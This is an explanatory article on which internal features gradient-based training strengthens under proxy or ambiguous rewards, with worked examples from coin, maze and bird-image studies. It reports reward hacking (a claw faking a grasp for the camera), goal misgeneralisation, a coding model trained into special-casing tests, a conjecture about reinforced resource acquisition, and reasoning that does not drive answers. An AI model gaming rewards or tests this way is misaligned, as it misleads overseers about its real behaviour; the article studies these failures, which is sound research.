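# Which internal features gradient-based training reinforces when the reward is a proxy

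## What does it mean for training to reinforce an internal feature?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually a neural network, by trial and reward. The network acts in an environment, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers train game-playing agents and language models this way. The reward depends only on what the scoring rule measures, but many other quantities vary inside the network as it works, and some of them tend to be high when reward arrives. If training strengthens those quantities too, the network may behave in unforeseen ways once they stop coinciding with reward.

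Developers cannot simply look up which quantities a network depends on. In their survey of research on neural network internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input, such as the pixels of a game screen, is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Training changes the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next.

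A feature is a quantity that the network computes and that tracks some property of the input or situation, such as the direction in which a coin lies. It may be the activity of one unit or a weighted sum over many units, which researchers describe as a direction in activation space. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four objects that are called features: single neurons, directions, the elements of a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations, and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). Barez and colleagues adopt a definition that requires a feature's activity both to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal effect on what the model does. The causal condition is too strict for studying training, because a network can compute a quantity that no later part of the network uses yet, and further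 training can lead the network to use it.

The weights through which a feature influences the output are its readout. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, study how networks lose old skills while learning new ones, and their toy model shows the division in its simplest form:

output = Σᵢ (w · φᵢ) fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is how much of property i is present in the input x, the vector φᵢ gives the direction and strength with which a layer encodes that property, and w is the vector of weights applied to the layer's activations to produce the output. The product w · φᵢ measures how strongly the output depends on feature i. It can be zero even when φᵢ is large, in which case the layer encodes the property clearly but the output doesn't depend on it.

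### Reward and policy gradients

Most networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the algorithm calculates whether a small increase would improve or worsen the training objective, and how steeply. Together, these slopes form the gradient. The algorithm then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats the process many times. When each step uses a random batch of data, the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

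A game does not supply a slope that connects its score to the network's weights, so reinforcement learning needs a detour. The network outputs a probability for each available action, and this rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy-gradient method samples an action, waits for the outcome and changes the weights as follows:

change in weights = η × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the weights that raises its logarithm fastest. The step size is η. The advantage A is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in the same situation. When A is negative, the step makes the action less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the gradient term as attributing the reward to the parameters that produced the action.

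The rule contains a situation, an action and a number, but no separate term for the property of the situation that led the network to choose the action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the rule's effect as raising the probability of actions correlated with high return, and the rule requires only that correlation. How the credit divides among the features that contributed to an action can be calculated from their activity and their readouts.

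### A coin beside a wall

A simple game illustrates the difficulty. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) adapted it from CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the attempt. In every training level, the coin is at the far right, next to a wall.

Suppose that the network computes two features, the direction of the coin and the direction of the wall. In training they always agree, so "towards the coin" and "towards the wall" produce the same movements and collect the same reward. The wall feature is an unrewarded correlated feature: the score never depends on the wall, yet the feature is active whenever the agent earns a reward. (The real agents' behaviour fitted "move right" better than "move to the wall", a refinement that the simplified example leaves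 out.)

### Activity, influence and behaviour

Saying that training "reinforced the wall feature" can mean three things. The feature's activity may have grown, so that the network computes a larger value for the same level or the feature is active in more of the situations the agent meets. Its influence may have grown, because a larger readout lets the same activity move the output further. Or the behaviour it drives, running to the wall, may have become more likely. In the field, "reinforce" usually refers to behaviour. For example, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field's algorithms, explains that the policy-gradient update reinforces good behaviours.

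The three can differ, as in this example with invented numbers. The agent can move only left or right. Each feature is +1 when its object lies to the right and −1 when it lies to the left, and each readout is 1. The score s for moving right is the sum of each feature times its readout, and the probability of moving right is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In a training level, s is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The table compares three changes, each made alone and each raising s to 3 in training.

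| Change to the network | Chance of moving right in training (coin and wall both on the right) | Chance of moving right with the coin on the left, wall on the right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Wall feature's activity doubles | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Wall feature's readout doubles | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Coin feature's readout doubles | 0.95 | 0.27 |

All three changed networks perform identically in training. Doubling the coin feature's readout makes the agent more likely to run to the wall in every training level, even though the wall feature is unchanged. An observer who watched only the agent's movements could conclude that training had reinforced wall-seeking, and would then wrongly expect the agent to run to the wall rather than follow the coin when the coin was moved.

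A feature's activity can also change without changing its influence. If the wall feature's activity doubles while its readout halves, the output stays the same. The difference still matters in a larger network, where several later computations may read the same feature, because stronger activity reaches all of them while a larger readout affects only one. A feature can become active more often without any change in how the network computes it. An agent that has learned to run right spends more time near the wall, so a feature that registers a nearby wall is active more of the time. Influence can grow with almost no change in behaviour. Once s has reached 6, the agent already moves right 99.8 per cent of the time, and raising s to 8 adds only about a fifth of a percentage point.

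Trained image classifiers show a similar separation, with correct labels in place of reward. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto separate backgrounds. In one training set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. On test images that included mismatched pairs, the network's accuracy for the worst-affected group was 38.4 per cent. This rose to 94 per cent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned good bird features, but the background had outweighed them in its predictions. Retraining only the last layer, on data in which background no longer predicted the bird, greatly improved the results. As *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending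 Representational Associations* (2024) points out, such retraining changes how much each feature contributes to the prediction without changing how easily an observer can decode it.

These networks had already trained on a large general image collection, which may be where the bird features came from, although Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other data without pretraining. The same repair only partly worked in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), which applied it to images that paired an easy handwritten digit with a harder photograph. The digit predicted the label perfectly in training. The repair raised accuracy from 49.24 to 68.12 per cent, against 87.75 per cent for a baseline model. Some of the information about the photograph had apparently not reached the last layer, so a better readout could not recover it.

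Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the top-right part of a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a middle layer of the agent's network with 128 channels, each a grid of activations, and found eleven that tracked the cheese's location. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations by hand often sent the agent towards the corresponding spot in the maze. The network therefore had a cheese feature that influenced the agent's behaviour. Yet in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split, the agent reached the cheese only about 71 per cent of the time, and its distance from the cheese helped predict which way it went.

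Mini and colleagues also replaced the eleven channels' values with values from other mazes. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. In a deep network, then, a feature's influence depends on the rest of the situation, whereas in the table above it is one fixed number. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than editing the channels did, so the channels don't account for all of the cheese's influence on the agent. A measurement of one identified feature may therefore miss other parts of the network that track the same property.

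### Wrong rewards and ambiguous rewards

An agent may run past the coin to the wall because of either of two flaws in its training. One possible flaw is a wrong reward. For example, a designer who wants the agent to collect coins might install a sensor that rewards it for touching the wall, because walls are easier to detect. This is a proxy reward, one that matches the designer's intention only imperfectly. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to correspond to the designer's actual preferences, and they define reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting that gap. In one of their examples, human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and earned the reward.

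Alternatively, the reward may be right but ambiguous. In the actual coin game, the agent earns a reward only for the coin, but its behaviour on the training levels is the same whether it is heading for the coin or the wall. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of the weights can both do well in training but behave differently in new conditions. Which one training reaches depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance, including the random starting weights. If the resulting agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation. This definition is based on behaviour and does not require the network to represent a goal internally, so a demonstration of goal misgeneralisation does not show whether any particular feature gained activity or influence.

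Langosco and colleagues offer a way to tell the two faults apart by checking how the unintended behaviour scores on the reward used in training. If the coin is moved to the left and the agent runs to the wall, the faulty wall sensor still gives full reward, while the correct coin reward gives none. A designer can correct a faulty sensor, but if the reward is already correct, the designer has to vary the levels or otherwise change what training favours. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can be present at once. An agent rewarded by the wall sensor might learn to move right, and then fail even to touch the wall in a level where the wall is on the left.

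Under either fault, the question is which features gradient-based training will strengthen among those active when reward arrives, and whether it strengthens their activity, their influence or only the behaviour they have in common. Ngo and colleagues propose the rule of thumb that, other things equal, policies are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. That is plausible where the correlations differ, but in the coin game both are perfect, so something else must determine which goal the policy learns.

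When two features would earn the same reward in training, we cannot tell from the training score which one was reinforced, and reinforcing the wrong one can do more harm than ordinary incompetence. Shah and colleagues examined another team's agent, which had learned alongside an expert guide that visited coloured spheres in the correct order. When they substituted a guide that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and accumulated negative rewards, though standing still would usually have earned about zero. Ngo and colleagues raise a similar concern about much more capable systems. Many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training across such tasks might consistently reinforce resource acquisition as a goal in itself. That remains a conjecture, and it depends on whether gradient descent strengthens features that merely accompany success.

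## Does a feature grow stronger because it is active when reward arrives?

A feature does not grow stronger just because it is active when reward arrives. In a network small enough to solve by hand, a feature gains influence on average only if it is active in situations where one action earns more reward than another. The wall beside the coin meets this condition, even though the agent gets no reward for reaching it. A feature that fails the condition can still grow if it shares a cause or some weights with something that gets credit, or by chance in the samples.

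### The gradient on a readout

Take again the agent that can only move left or right. Feature i has activity hᵢ and readout vᵢ, and the agent moves right with probability

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = Σᵢ vᵢhᵢ

Suppose that each attempt consists of a single move, and let R(right) and R(left) be the rewards that the two moves would earn in a given situation. The expected reward there is p × R(right) + (1 − p) × R(left). A small change in vᵢ affects it only through p. The slope of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), and the slope of s with respect to vᵢ is hᵢ. Multiplying these slopes and averaging over all situations gives

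expected gradient on vᵢ = average of hᵢ × p(1 − p) × [R(right) − R(left)]

A feature gets no credit in situations where its activity is zero. The middle factor is largest, at 0.25, when the agent is undecided, and it falls to about 0.0025 once s reaches 6, so an agent that already acts confidently learns little more. The bracket measures how much the choice affects reward. It is negative when left gives the higher reward, and the readout then moves towards favouring left. If the agent is undecided and the reward difference is the same size in both kinds of situation, a feature that is equally active when right is better and when left is better gets no net credit, because the updates cancel.

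Most tasks involve many moves, and the same reasoning carries over. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved what researchers call the policy gradient theorem:

gradient of expected performance = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

Here d(s) is how often the current policy visits situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected long-run reward after taking action a there. With two actions, the theorem reduces to the formula for vᵢ with Q in place of R. It has no separate term for how a change in policy alters which situations the agent visits, because Q already covers the later consequences of each action. The sampled update η × A × ∇ log π(a | s) follows this gradient on average. A calculus rule links the two: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. OpenAI's tutorial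 *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization* calls this the log-derivative trick.

### A level where every move pays

A made-up example shows the difference between being active during reward and getting credit for it. All readouts start at zero, so the agent moves right half the time. In half the situations, the coin and the wall are both on the right, and only moving right earns a reward of 1. The other half are free levels, where either move earns a reward of 1. One feature detects the coin, one detects the wall, one detects the free level, and a fourth is always on. Each feature has activity 1 when it is on and 0 otherwise.

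| Feature | Average reward while it is active | Expected gradient on its readout |
|---|---|---|
| Coin on the right | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Wall on the right | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Free level | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always on | 0.75 | 0.125 |

For the coin feature, the calculation is 0.5 (the share of situations) × 1 (activity) × 0.25 × (1 − 0) = 0.125. For the free-level feature, the bracket is 1 − 1, so the product is zero and the readout does not change, even though reward is highest when this feature is active. The coin feature gains, although it is active when reward is below the overall average of 0.75. A rule that strengthened whatever correlated with reward across situations would wrongly strengthen the free-level feature and fail to strengthen the coin feature.

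Training strengthens the wall feature and the always-on feature exactly as much as the coin feature. The always-on feature carries no information about the level, but moving right is never worse than moving left in this example, so a constant push to the right is reinforced as much as following the coin's direction. This fits the behavior of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which seemed to have learned to move right rather than to seek the wall.

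The result for the free level holds beyond this example. Sutton and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the value of every action in a situation leaves the expected gradient unchanged, even if that amount differs between situations. The amount cancels out because raising the probability of one action lowers the probabilities of the others by the same total. They also consider policies that use features of each available action. In these policies, a feature affects the gradient only through the difference between its value for an action and its average across the available actions.

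*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of credit based on the same idea. Its contribution coefficient is the chance of reaching a rewarding outcome after a particular action, divided by the chance under the agent's usual mix of actions, minus one. In the coin levels, moving right would score 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, and moving left would score −1. In the free levels, both would score 0 because the agent would have collected the reward anyway.

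Free levels can still matter if the agent can choose to enter them. If a door leads to one, opening the door has a higher long-run value than walking past, and the features active at the door are credited for the choice. The free-level feature will then be active more often, although its own readout has not changed.

A feature's activity also affects its credit. Suppose the wall feature has activity 2 and the coin feature has activity 1, perhaps because the wall fills more of the screen. The wall's readout then receives a credit of 0.25, and the coin's receives 0.125. After one step of size η, the wall contributes 0.25η × 2 = 0.5η to the score for moving right, and the coin contributes 0.125η. Although the wall predicts reward no better than the coin, its contribution is four times as large because its activity multiplies both the credit and the new readout. Over many steps, each feature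 can also reduce the credit left for the other by making the agent confident.

How widely a feature is active matters in a similar way. A feature active in only a tenth of the coin levels receives 0.0125. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the same effect in language models, where general rules of thumb apply in more places than narrow ones, so training updates them more overall.

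### How a feature's activity changes

The weights that feed into a feature follow a different rule from its readout. Suppose that hᵢ is a weighted sum of inputs xⱼ, with incoming weights wᵢⱼ. A change in wᵢⱼ reaches the output only by changing hᵢ, which then passes through the readout vᵢ. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the slopes along that path:

expected gradient on wᵢⱼ = average of xⱼ × vᵢ × p(1 − p) × [R(right) − R(left)]

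The gradient on the incoming weights is therefore proportional to the feature's readout. In the example every readout starts at zero, so no feature's activity changes on the first step. After that step the wall and coin features have positive readouts, and training begins to increase their activity in the coin levels. If a feature had a negative readout, which favours moving left, training would reduce its activity in those levels instead. A readout of zero can still grow, because the connection exists and the feature is active. If a feature has no connection to the output, even through other features, training does not directly reinforce its activity or its influence.

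These two rules complicate the common description of reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever computations led to reward. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, simple policy-gradient training increases the influence of the patterns inside a network that "voted for" the rewarded actions. The essay treats a pattern's influence as its responsibility for what the system does, which an experimenter could measure by removing the pattern and seeing how much the action probabilities change. By that measure, no feature in the worked example had any influence at the start. All readouts were zero, so the agent moved at random and removing the wall feature would have changed nothing. Its readout still grew. The description fits incoming weights, whose updates depend on how a feature votes, but a readout grows according to how the feature could have helped,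 whether or not it did.

A reader commenting on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an experiment with coding models, makes the more general point that when a network produces a good output, the gradient favours whatever change to the weights most easily makes that output more likely. That change may strengthen a different computation from the one that produced the output. The commenter still expects that training often strengthens the original computation too. One reason is that, by the chain rule, a pathway that already has large weights passes a larger gradient back to the weights before it.

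### Shared causes and shared weights

A feature without direct credit can grow if something upstream of it receives credit. Suppose an early unit detects any object near the right edge of the screen. The coin feature copies this unit's activity. A bystander feature doubles the unit's activity but has no connection to the output. The unit's activity is 1 in the coin levels, set by a single incoming weight of 1, and 0 in the free levels. The coin feature's readout is also 1, so p in the coin levels is 0.73.

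The unit's incoming weight affects reward through the coin feature, and its expected gradient is 0.5 × 0.197 ≈ 0.10. After a step of size η, the activity of the coin feature, which received the credit, rises by about 0.10η, while the bystander's rises by about 0.20η. If the bystander switched on only when the early unit passed some threshold, the stronger unit would also switch it on in more levels. Any later training that connected the bystander to the output would then be connecting a more active feature than before.

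The same calculation works for any quantity inside a network. Let g be that quantity and J the expected reward. A small training step changes the weights by η∇J, and the resulting change in g is approximately

change in g ≈ η × (∇g · ∇J)

The dot product multiplies each weight's effect on g by its effect on expected reward and adds up the results. So g rises if the weight changes that raise expected reward also raise g, falls if they lower g, and stays the same if g and expected reward depend on entirely separate weights. In the example, the only weight that affects the bystander has a slope of 2 on the bystander's activity and about 0.10 on expected reward, which gives the 0.20η found above. Quantitative genetics has a formula of the same form, with genetic covariances in place of overlapping gradients.

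The formula applies even if g plays no part in earning the reward. For example, g could be a feature's activity on a level that never appears in training, or the probability of some behaviour in an unrelated situation. Most weights in a large network serve many purposes, so a reward for one behaviour will usually move many other quantities at least slightly. Whether g rises or falls depends on both gradients, which can't be determined from the correlation between g and reward in the training data. The approximation also holds for only one small step at a time. Many practical training algorithms rescale the step separately for each weight, in which case the sum must use the actual changes in the weights instead of η∇J.

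### Lucky samples

Everything so far concerns averages, but a training run uses a limited number of samples. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) explains that SGD uses an estimate that varies at random around the true expected gradient.

Suppose that the algorithm multiplies each update by the raw reward instead of the advantage. In a free level, the agent collects 1 whether it moves left or right. The update raises the free-level readout by 0.5η after a move right and lowers it by 0.5η after a move left. These changes cancel over many samples, but ten free levels contain exactly five moves each way only about a quarter of the time. In a batch of twenty levels, ten of each kind, the free-level readout typically shifts up or down by about 0.08η, compared with an average gain of 0.125η for the coin. In a batch a hundred times larger, the random shift shrinks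 to about 0.008η.

This kind of credit goes to whatever features were active when a lucky action was followed by reward. Its direction varies from batch to batch, while the coin's gain keeps the same sign, so the coin feature becomes the stronger one over a long run. The free-level readout still does not return to zero, because its expected gradient is zero wherever it ends up and nothing corrects the drift. In the extreme case of a reward that carried no information, there would be no consistent difference between actions to outweigh the noise.

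Using the advantage, which subtracts the expected reward as a baseline, removes much of this noise. The expected reward in a free level is 1, so the advantage of either move is 0 and no sample from that level changes the readout. Sutton and colleagues point out that subtracting such a baseline leaves the average update unchanged but can greatly affect its variance. Subtracting the overall average reward of 0.75 helps less, because it would still leave random pushes of 0.125η after each move in a free level. When training language models, developers often use the average reward of several answers to the same question as the baseline, so a question that the model always answers correctly produces no push.

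Even an exact baseline leaves noise in longer tasks. Meulemans and colleagues attribute it to chance events in the environment and the agent's own later choices, which also affect the total reward after an action. If an agent picks up a key and then finds an unrelated treat, a simple algorithm credits the key along with everything else the agent did beforehand. It needs many repetitions to separate the actions that led to the treat from those that didn't. Earlier researchers tried to reduce this noise by measuring how much each action contributed to reaching a particular later state, but Meulemans and colleagues show that this can credit actions that made no difference to reward. Almost every action leaves some trace in a detailed state, such as a slightly different screen image, and so appears to have contributed to reaching it.

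### Reasoning that does not affect the answer

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the final answer. Each word or word fragment is then a sampled action. When the answer earns a high reward, the update makes all the text before it more likely too, including remarks that had nothing to do with getting it right.

On average, the irrelevant remarks earn nothing directly. Consider a point in the text where the model writes a certain remark with probability q. Given everything written so far, the choice is random, so comparing samples with and without the remark works like a randomised trial. The expected gradient on the score for writing it is

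q(1 − q) × [average reward with the remark − average reward without it]

If the remark doesn't affect the reward, the bracket is zero, but the remark can still become more common. Suppose a model starts half its solutions with an equation, which leads to a correct answer 80 per cent of the time, and half with a guess, which leads to one 40 per cent of the time. It adds "let me double-check" after 90 per cent of equations and 10 per cent of guesses, but the remark changes nothing that follows. Solutions with the remark are correct 76 per cent of the time, and solutions without it 44 per cent. Among solutions that start the same way, the remark makes no difference, so the decision to use an equation gets direct credit but the decision to write the remark doesn't. Once the model uses an equation 90 per cent of the time, the remark appears in 82 per cent of solutions, up from 50.

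A model may also keep writing a line of reasoning after it stops being useful. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* develops this idea from an experiment by Arditi and colleagues in *Do models say what they learn?*. A language model approved or rejected loan applications and was rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. Early in training, writing that an applicant is Canadian might make the model more likely to approve the loan, and training would reinforce the sentence. Later, the model might use the nationality directly from the application when it answers. The sentence would then have no effect on reward, so training would put no pressure on the model to strengthen or remove it.

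Prompted by the essay, Arditi tested whether the trained model still needed to reason before answering. With reasoning, its recommendations matched the hidden rule 99.5 per cent of the time. When he forced it to answer immediately, they matched 73.6 per cent of the time with the original instructions and 81.3 per cent with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. The essay attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. It could equally mean that reasoning still helped in some cases, and the test cannot distinguish the two explanations.

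The essay also reports that training tended to make the model mention an attribute, such as income, more often if using it had correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if using it had correlated with wrong ones. The essay concludes that reasoning need only correlate with reward to be reinforced. But mentioning an attribute can affect the answer that follows, so direct credit for that effect could explain the trend even if training doesn't reinforce text that has no effect on the answer.

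Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a small language model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the answers. To measure how much the reasoning mattered, they cut it off after each word or word fragment, forced the model to answer, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning. The resulting importance score fell during training on 19 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1, close to no effect. They suggest that such reasoning may be a justification after the fact or a by-product of training. On the tasks where reasoning mattered least by the end of training, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better.

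Reasoning did reliably become more important on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, as one would expect if training reinforces reasoning where it helps. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for the importance of the reasoning, its importance also rose, with no loss of accuracy. Their measure shows that text with little effect can survive training on outcomes. It does not track whether particular useless phrases became more frequent, so it cannot confirm the route through a shared cause.

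Text that looks useless may also help the model reach its answer. According to *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, models' accuracy fell sharply when they received only the readable parts of their own reasoning. However, across repeated answers to the same question, the amount of unreadable text did not meaningfully correlate with success. Useless text also stops being neutral if training penalizes length, because an idle remark then lowers the reward and the bracket in the formula is negative. A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* expects such a penalty to eliminate most useless text, and the essay's author agrees that it probably would.

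The average of zero depends on the model learning from its own samples, produced under the same instructions it trains on. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes what can happen otherwise. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for them. It wrote special cases 28 per cent of the time. They kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and trained the model to imitate them with the instructions removed. On new problems from the same set, the model then wrote special cases more often than before training. When the experimenters left the instructions in place during training, the rate fell.

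The model was trained to imitate selected solutions, not by reinforcement learning, so every sentence in those solutions became more likely and no rejected samples counteracted this. Half the reasoning in the solutions mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. The original instructions had encouraged such thoughts, so they were more common in the training text than they would otherwise have been, even though every final answer was honest. GPT-4o also wrote more special cases after training on the same solutions, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, wrote fewer. Every model wrote more special cases when the instructions were removed than when they were kept. The experimenters did not train any model on the answers alone, which would have shown how much of the effect came through the reasoning text.

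## When several features predict reward equally well, which one wins?

When several features predict reward equally well, the one that grows fastest early in training usually ends up with most of the influence. How fast a feature grows depends on how well it predicts reward, how active it is, how easily the network can extract it and how strong it was at the start. A feature that is easy to extract can therefore gain more influence than one that predicts reward more reliably. Most of the evidence comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns to match correct labels, and only some of it carries over to training on rewards.

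### How an early lead compounds

A single training step gives more credit to the more active feature, as in the coin and wall example, and this advantage multiplies over many steps. One example is a network with a separate path for each feature. Each path multiplies the feature's input by an incoming weight w and then by a readout v, so the strength of the path is u = w × v. The network adds up the paths' outputs, and training moves the total towards a target of +1 for right or −1 for left.

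The gradient on w is proportional to v, and the gradient on v is proportional to w. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, and the strength of the path grows as

du/dt = 2 × s × error × u

Here t is training time, and the error is the fraction of the target that the output has not yet reached. The correlation between the feature's input and the target, s, is the average of their product, so it is higher for inputs that agree with the target more often and for inputs that are larger. Because u appears on the right-hand side, a path that is already strong grows faster.

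Suppose the coin and the wall both always indicate the correct move, but the wall's input is ±1.5 and the coin's is ±1. Then s is 1.5 for the wall and 1 for the coin. Both paths start at a strength of 0.01. If the error stayed at 1, the wall path would grow as 0.01 × e³ᵗ and the coin path as 0.01 × e²ᵗ. By the time the wall path reached 0.5, the coin path would be at about 0.14.

The error shrinks as the output approaches the target. Both paths share that error, so they slow down by the same factor. The coin path is still at 0.14 when the wall path reaches 0.5. Growth stops when the error reaches zero, with the wall path at about 0.57 and the coin path at about 0.15. Multiplying each path's strength by the size of its input gives that feature's share of the final output. The table compares this result with three variations.

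| Network | Wall's share of the output | Coin's share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, readouts start at 0 | 69% | 31% |
| Two layers, both paths start at 0.01 | 85% | 15% |
| Two layers, both paths start at 0.0001 | 97% | 3% |
| Two layers, wall starts at 0.01 and coin at 0.1 | 29% | 71% |

The second layer widens the gap, and smaller starting weights widen it further because the wall path must grow more before the error reaches zero. A tenfold head start for the coin reverses the outcome. If the two features had the same s, the ratio between their paths would never change, and the random starting weights would decide which feature dominated.

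Larger linear networks follow a similar law. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, give the standard derivation for a two-layer linear network with many inputs and outputs. For each independent pattern in the data, the amount the network has learned, σ, grows at the rate 2σ(s − σ), where s is the pattern's strength. The time needed to learn a pattern is proportional to 1/s, so the network learns stronger patterns first. Researchers call this tendency, and several related ones, simplicity bias. Each pattern here has its own error, s − σ, so the network eventually learns the weaker patterns too. It does not fully learn a weaker feature when a stronger one removes the error that would have driven the learning.

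### Gradient starvation

The coin path in the example stopped at 0.15 even though the coin always indicated the correct move. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in *Gradient Starvation*, using classifiers trained with cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An example that the network classifies confidently adds almost nothing to the gradient, whichever feature produced the confidence. Features the network has not yet learned then receive too little gradient to develop.

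In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After the points were shifted slightly, which opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training did not make it use the vertical position, and neither did a different optimiser, a different architecture or several standard ways of discouraging overfitting.

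Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that a stronger feature can reduce the network's final response to a weaker one, rather than only delaying it. The proof covers two weakly coupled features, two classes and a network so wide that its internal features barely change during training, a simplification known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. It also assumes a small penalty on large weights. When they replaced the weight penalty with a penalty on large outputs, the network in the plane example learned a curved boundary again. That fits the explanation, because a network whose predictions cannot become very confident always has some error left to learn from.

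Starvation can also help if the dominant feature remains reliable after training, because it can keep the network from learning weaker features that would only have fitted noise.

### Availability and predictive value

The larger input made the wall feature more available. Availability is how easily a network can extract a feature, as distinct from how well the feature predicts the label or reward. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, separated availability from predictiveness using artificial images. They showed one of ten shapes in each image, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and controlled how well each property predicted the label. After training two standard types of image classifier, they measured how accurately a linear decoder could recover each property from the upper layers.

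When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour became much easier to decode than shape. When shape and texture both predicted it perfectly, shape was easier to decode. In untrained networks, too, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. In some layers, training even made the less decodable property harder to decode than it had been before, although it predicted every label.

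Another of their tests varied how strongly a second property correlated with the one that determined the label. In most cases the second property was no easier to decode after training than before, and it was often harder. Training made it slightly easier to decode only at the highest correlation tested, a matching probability of 0.9. Correlation with the right answer therefore usually did not strengthen a property's representation when a perfect predictor was also present. However, decoding does not measure how much a property influences the output.

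In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list held an easy feature that a single layer could extract, and the other half held a hard feature that the network could find only by combining several inputs. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. To measure each feature's influence, they tested the network on data in which one of the two features was useless. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time. The easy feature remained fairly decodable even when it did not predict the label at all, whereas the hard feature was reliably decodable only when the network used it.

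In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) later varied predictive value and availability independently and confirmed that availability can outweigh predictive value. On natural images, standard vision networks relied on incidental features more than their predictive value justified. Under the paper's theory, this bias is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, but not in a linear network.

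The linear coin-and-wall network did favour the more available feature, which seems to contradict that theory. The two may be compatible because the coin and the wall never disagreed, so many combinations of them matched the target perfectly, and their growth rates determined which one the network reached. If two features sometimes disagree, a linear network trained on squared error has a single best combination, which accounts for the size of each input. Long enough training approaches that combination from almost any starting point.

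Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for when a misleading feature leads early in training. They call the intended feature the core feature and the misleading one the spurious feature. The spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples, and it grows faster at first if

βˢ × (2α − 1) > βᶜ

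where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label minus the share where it disagrees. If it agrees 95 per cent of the time, it needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature to lead. At 75 per cent it has to be twice as strong, and at 50 per cent no amount of strength is enough.

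When the condition holds, the expected loss early in training is lower than random guessing would give on examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and higher on the others. The proof assumes the NTK regime and covers only early training. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a standard image network on the waterbird and landbird photographs and recorded its outputs for the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The background output settled much sooner than the bird output.

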